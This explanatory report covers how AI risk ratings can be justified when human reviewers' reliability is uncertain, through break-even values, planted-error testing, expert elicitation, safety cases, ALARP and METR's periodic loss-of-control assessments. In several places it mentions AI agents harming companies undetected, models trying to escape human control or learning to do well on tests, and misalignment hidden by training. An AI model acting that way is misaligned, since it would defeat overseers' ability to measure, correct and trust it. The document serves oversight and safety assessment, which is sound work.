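A company can adapt the drivers' test by planting a command that looks dangerous but is harmless to run in the work of people who do not expect it. To justify a tenfold reduction in risk at 95% confidence, it would need 29 reviewers to all catch the command. A much smaller test could expose a very weak safeguard. If reviewers did as poorly as Anthropic's testers, a test of only two would show at least one miss more than 98% of the time.

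The drivers' test measures a population, but a company may depend on two particular engineers. If the company tested the same two people 29 times, they would soon learn to expect planted commands. Weitzel points out that car makers have to repeat the test for each system specification, and an AI developer may change its model several times a year.

The 30-minute rule suggests that assessors should credit a person supervising a fast system only if the system waits for that person's decision before acting. Otherwise, an agent can delete files before the person has time to read a warning. A stop button pressed afterwards deserves credit only for the harm it can still prevent.

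The American military standard also has a way to assess software without estimating how often it fails. How thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software depends on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* states that programmes must assess hazards from AI as part of the same safety process.

If the harm could be catastrophic, the standard requires the most thorough work even when an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. The requirement drops one level if someone else must complete the software's command and there are also redundant, independent protections against each hazard. One engineer's approval of an agent's proposal would not be enough to lower the requirement. A programme that does not finish the most thorough work must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

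This avoids giving credit for a reviewer whose performance nobody has measured. But the required work includes analysing the software's design and code, which would reveal much less about a language model because most of its behaviour comes from training.

None of these limits transfers well to attackers. The ceiling of 0.1 for operators rests on the assumption that they are trying to prevent the accident, and the drivers' test rests on the assumption that a random sample represents the people whose behaviour matters. Neither assumption holds for someone looking for a way past a safeguard.

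## Ways to justify a rating when the human part has no reliable number

An assessor who cannot say how often a reviewer will miss an error can often still defend a rating. The assessor can work out how well people would have to perform for the rating to hold, test whether they perform that well, and ask experts about whatever nobody can test. The assessor then writes an argument that states which assumptions the rating depends on. The company still has to decide whether to reduce the risk further and what would make the rating out of date.

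### Finding the break-even value

A break-even value is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the rating changes. In the server example, the AI agent proposes ten damaging changes a year, each engineer misses 1 in 10, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. The company calls the risk low below 0.002 damaging events a year and medium from 0.002 to 0.02. If the second engineer's miss rate is *m*, the expected number of events a year is

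10 × 0.1 × *m* × 0.01 = 0.01 × *m*

The risk is therefore low only if *m* is below 0.2. The assessor has to show that the second engineer misses fewer than 1 in 5 damaging changes, not that the figure is exactly 1 in 10. The rating would be medium at worst, even if the second engineer caught nothing.

The first engineer's break-even miss rate is also 0.2, because the two miss rates enter the formula in the same way. The two HEART estimates of the engineer's actual miss rate, 0.14 and 0.252, fall on opposite sides of that limit, so the label depends on which analyst is right about time pressure. Averaging the estimates gives 0.196, which would make the label low but is too close to the limit to justify it. The company would learn more by measuring how long the engineer has for each review.

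Break-even values can also turn a technical judgement into a simpler question. If *r* is the chance that the second engineer repeats the first one's mistake, as in THERP's formulas for linked errors, the break-even point is where

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.1 = 0.2

which gives *r* = 1/9, between THERP's "low" link (1 in 20) and its "moderate" link (1 in 7). Instead of debating which word fits, the analysts can ask whether the second engineer repeats the first one's mistakes more than 1 time in 9.

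Changing one number at a time can make a rating look more robust than it is. The risk stays low only if the product of the two engineers' miss rates is below 0.02. If the engineers are equally good, each must miss fewer than about 1 in 7. Two engineers who each miss 15% would make the rating medium, even though 15% is well under the 20% limit found by changing one engineer's rate alone.

Sometimes the company can justify the rating without a number for the human part. If the backup failed less than 1 time in 500, the risk would be low even with no credit for the second engineer. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 restorations without a failure. That is a lot, but the company can automate restorations, unlike an engineer's attention.

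The uncertain quantity can also be confidence in a claim. In the invented calculation about misalignment, the risk was 0.028% if the model lacked covert abilities and 2.6% if it had them. A company willing to accept a 0.1% risk would need to be more than 97% confident that the model lacked them, but the assessor was only 90% confident.

A break-even calculation needs a numerical boundary between ratings. Anthropic's published verdicts of "very low" and "low" have no numerical limits, so an outsider cannot work out how wrong an assumption would have to be before the rating changed. A break-even value also does not show what the true value is, and estimating that requires evidence.

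### Testing people in realistic conditions

The formula behind the car makers' test of drivers also applies to reviewers. The table shows how many damaging changes a company must plant to support a claim at 95% confidence, depending on how many the reviewer misses.

| Claim about the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 5 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
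| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Finding the break-even value first saves work, since the low rating needs 14 successes in a row rather than 29. Before it starts, the company must fix the number of trials and the number of misses it will allow. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

Good reviewers often fail a short test. An engineer whose true miss rate is 1 in 10 is well within the limit but would catch all 14 planted changes only 23% of the time. To give that engineer about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to plant about 90 changes and allow up to 11 misses. Failing a short test is therefore weak evidence that the engineer is bad, although the company still can't claim the credit.

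The test also has to match the claim. The second engineer's limit of 1 in 5 applies to changes that the first engineer has already missed, which are probably harder to catch than average. The company should show the second engineer those changes, with the first engineer's approval attached if it would normally be visible. If the first engineer misses 1 in 10, the company needs to plant about 140 changes to collect 14 missed ones. A company that tests the second engineer on fresh examples instead is assuming that the two engineers' errors are independent.

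Planting errors in live work, known as seeding, tests engineers under their usual workload, with their usual screens and interruptions. It also helps the company estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose that in one year the first engineer catches 27 of 30 planted changes and 9 real ones. If the engineer is equally good at catching both, there were probably about ten real errors, of which one was missed. The company can use this estimate to check the figure of ten damaging proposals a year, which would be too low if it had counted only the proposals its reviewers caught.

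Seeding is also difficult in practice. The system must stop a planted change from running even if both engineers approve it. With a handful of planted changes a month, collecting enough for a firm conclusion can take a year, and the agent may have changed by then.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Tests can't measure some quantities, such as how many people would try to misuse a model, so assessors rely on experts, whose opinions vary in quality. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting these opinions and checking how much to trust them.

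The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one of the best-known versions, called the classical model. Analysts ask each expert for a best estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Along with the questions the assessment needs answered, they include some whose answers they know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. An expert scores well on these if the ranges contain the true answers about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be useful. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who scored well.

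Suppose the company asks two experts for 90% ranges on ten questions with known answers, such as what share of last month's planted changes the reviewers caught. Expert A's ranges contain nine of the answers and expert B's contain four. An expert whose ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the answer would do as badly as B only about 1 time in 7,000, so the company gives B almost no weight. Both experts then estimate the second engineer's miss rate on changes that the first has missed. B gives a range of 0.08 to 0.12, which would have made the low rating look safe. A gives 0.05 to 0.4, with a best estimate of 0.15, which suggests that the rating is probably low but could well be medium.

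Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how an early estimate, perhaps from a colleague, can keep later judgements close to it even when new information points elsewhere. Analysts can limit this by collecting each expert's answers privately before any discussion. Murphy and Matthews also point out that teams have strong incentives to call risks manageable, because a higher rating may delay a launch or require more spending. Scoring experts on test questions does not solve that problem, because an expert can answer those questions honestly and still bias the one answer that affects the launch. At least some of the experts should therefore have no stake in the launch.

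Instead of asking people for likelihoods, Murphy and Matthews propose 64 factors that an assessor can document or measure. To assess the likelihood of a bias incident, for example, the assessor checks whether the team has tested for bias, whether the use is new, and how often such incidents have happened before. An auditor can verify these facts, which is an advantage over a guess. But somebody must still decide how much each factor counts, and a factor that records only whether a test took place gives credit for the test whatever it found, much like Canada's points for mitigation. The method also adds the factors together, so several good scores can offset one fatal weakness. In the server formula, by contrast, a backup that always fails gets no credit.

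SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff scored companies' safety frameworks, has applied expert elicitation to AI-assisted cyberattacks. In risk models published in 2025, its researchers divided attacks into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts gave estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts. They linked the estimates to AI models' scores on standard hacking tests, then ran a simulation to combine the uncertainties.

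Such a model shows which step contributes most to the risk, and it is easy to update when a new AI system gets a higher score. However, experts still have to judge how a test score relates to a criminal's success. Using many simulated experts may help less than expected, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Experts' scores on questions with known answers are most informative when those questions resemble the unknown one. An expert who predicts reviewers' catch rates well has shown some skill at predicting reviewers. There are no comparable questions with known answers about an AI system undermining a government, so an analyst who uses scores to weight experts' judgments on that subject has to assume that skill at other questions carries over.

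### Writing a safety case that says what would defeat it

A safety case connects this evidence to the rating. Engineers have used safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The assessor must state each claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and name what would show it to be false. A case for the low rating in the server example might contain the claims below.

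| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change goes through review | A test of the agent's permissions | A change in the server's logs with no matching review |
| The agent proposes about ten damaging changes a year | Review records, corrected using planted changes | A new version of the agent |
| The second engineer misses fewer than 1 in 5 of the changes the first missed | 14 such changes, all caught | A cut in the time allowed for each review |
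| The backup fails about 1 time in 100 | Restoration trials under emergency conditions | The agent gaining access to the backup |

The third column is often the most useful because it lists what people outside the assessment should watch for. An administrator who gives the agent a new permission may know nothing about the rating, but can check a short list of things that would invalidate it.

Outside reviewers can use the same idea. Early in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers cannot tell how well they supported the rating.

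Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for frontier AI don't follow enough of the method the name implies. They say developers mainly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a successful test is only one step in showing this. They want developers to start the case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model, with evidence about choices such as what to leave out of the training data.

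They also find cases that lack an argument. One published template uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. This gap matters most for the human parts of a rating. For example, "The engineers reviewed every change" is evidence, but it supports a claim about damaging changes only when combined with an argument that reviewers catch them.

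Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what the company had already decided. Feakins and colleagues see a version of this worry in an objection from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That answers part of the objection, but a team that has to argue for safety still has a reason to look harder for support than for problems. It helps to state in advance what evidence would defeat the argument, particularly if somebody outside the team chooses it.

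Their own example shows how easy it is to give mitigations too much credit, even in a careful case. To limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, they suggest training it on human feedback, then training it with deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. Both methods train the same model, so a request that gets past one may well get past the other. An assessor would need to test the second method on the requests that got past the first, just as the company has to test its second engineer.

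### When a company may stop reducing the risk

Even a well-supported low rating doesn't settle whether the company should do more. British safety law uses a test called ALARP, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, not just slightly greater than the benefit.

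Suppose the server company could buy an automatic test that independently blocks nine in ten damaging changes. The test costs £50,000 a year, and each damaging event would cause £10 million of harm. The value of the test depends on how good the second engineer is at catching damaging changes.

| | Second engineer misses 1 in 10 | No credit for the second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year without the test | 0.001 | 0.01 |
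| Events prevented per year | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| Value of the harm prevented | £9,000 | £90,000 |
| Cost divided by value | 5.6 | 0.56 |

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify the test only if the second engineer deserved no credit. Under ALARP, the answer depends on what counts as "grossly" disproportionate. British regulators have no fixed figure, though nuclear inspectors have used factors from 2 to 10 as a starting point. With a factor of 10, the company should buy the test in both cases, so it doesn't need to know how good the engineer is. With a factor of 3, it could refuse if the engineer missed 1 in 10, so it would need to estimate the miss rate.

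Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI partly because of a problem with rating extreme harms. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk, and only the maximum rating makes sense. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting the person responsible for a risk go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, so a developer that uses ALARP must still give the harm a finite severity and say how likely it is.

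A company can also pass the ALARP test with a large risk if reducing it would be very expensive. The Health and Safety Executive therefore treats some risks as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever it costs to reduce them. Its guideline limit for the chance of death from an industrial activity is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. ALARP applies below those limits. AI developers have no equivalent limits, and a developer that judges its own costs has an interest in finding them disproportionate. Most of the people who would be harmed are also outside the company, and Feakins and colleagues think regulators and users should have a say in how much risk remains.

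### Deciding when to rate again

A rating needs triggers, which are events that require somebody to repeat the assessment. The evidence that would defeat the safety case supplies most of them. The server company might reassess the risk whenever any of these happens:

- The agent's developer releases a new version.
- The agent gains a permission, especially over the backup.
- The agent proposes 15 damaging changes within a year.
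- One of the engineers leaves, or has less time for each review.
- An engineer misses at least 3 in a batch of 10 planted changes.

A trigger should come before the break-even point so that the company has time to respond. The rating becomes medium at 20 damaging proposals a year, so the trigger could be set at 15. Missing data should also count as a trigger, since a month with no planted changes in the records may mean that the monitoring has stopped.

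Triggers based on small samples are imprecise. An engineer who still misses 1 in 10 would set off the last trigger in about 7% of batches, and one who now misses 4 in 10 would set it off in about 83%. But at the break-even rate of 1 in 5, it would go off only 32% of the time. The company could use larger batches, but it would have to wait longer for each result.

For frontier models, Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning a risk level at fixed points, starting with a forecast of the model's capabilities before training and continuing after release. METR goes further in separating ratings from product launches, and considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a launch is a poor time to assess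 risks that arise inside the company.

### How METR assesses loss of control

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of the periodic approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR says its broad access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

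In October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment. A related proposal, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, sets out three subjects for investigation:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
- Control: whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
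- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

The first two correspond roughly to the probability of misalignment and the share of harm left unmitigated in Anthropic's formula. Acceleration shortens the time any rating stays valid, so a company whose models improve twice as fast has to repeat its assessment sooner.

The approach also changes what readers can learn about missing evidence. In its November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is modest because Anthropic could still remove the evidence, but it at least lets readers know which conclusions they must take on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms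 to govern later work.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, which removes one reason to be lenient, but companies do give it free access to their models. METR needs their cooperation to keep that access, so published evidence is an important check on METR as well as on the developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so checking a structured safety case is premature. Cotra thinks investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions, other companies could copy what works, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

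This priority differs from that of Feakins and colleagues, who want a better argument built over the model's whole life. The two are compatible in principle, since a safety case needs both evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to a decision. In practice, they differ on what to do while the evidence is thin. A developer that writes a full safety case now may produce paper safety, but one that only publishes findings still has to decide whether to release its model.

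### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits want developers or governments to state the largest acceptable probability of a given harm. Caputo and colleagues argue that a numerical estimate measures the risk a system poses, while a test of its abilities shows only that something harmful is possible. Numerical estimates can also be added across several companies to give the total risk the public bears.

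Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, responds to the objection that nobody can put a figure on an event that has never happened. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The comparison shows that institutions can work with such estimates, but not that the estimates are accurate. An insurer with many policies can also survive some bad estimates more easily than the public could survive a badly underestimated catastrophe.

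Sceptics doubt that the numbers would mean much. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more capable. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. Setting a maximum allowed risk can also distort the estimate, since a team that must show a risk below 1% has a reason to choose assumptions that give 0.9%.

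A limit on risk would have to specify whether it applies to the central estimate or the top of the range. Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism with AI help is 1.0% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. If a government set the limit at 2%, the central estimate would pass and the top of the range would fail by a wide margin. Using the central estimate ignores most of the uncertainty, while using the top of the range counts that uncertainty against the developer, giving the developer a reason to collect better evidence. But for some risks no evidence could narrow the range in time, and a limit applied to the top of the range would then be a ban in practice.

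Cotra disagrees with Caputo and colleagues mainly about how soon numbers become useful, and the answer may vary by subject. Caputo and colleagues would not use numbers for every risk, and Cotra wants shared technical standards once researchers understand the risk well enough to write them.

Caputo and colleagues regard cybersecurity as a good place to start. Smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones, and organisations already report many incidents, so researchers can compare forecasts with what happens. A developer could publish its estimate of how many intrusions of a given size its models will contribute to over the next year, along with the number that would change its rating. At the end of that year, outsiders could score the forecast the way Cooke's method scores an expert.
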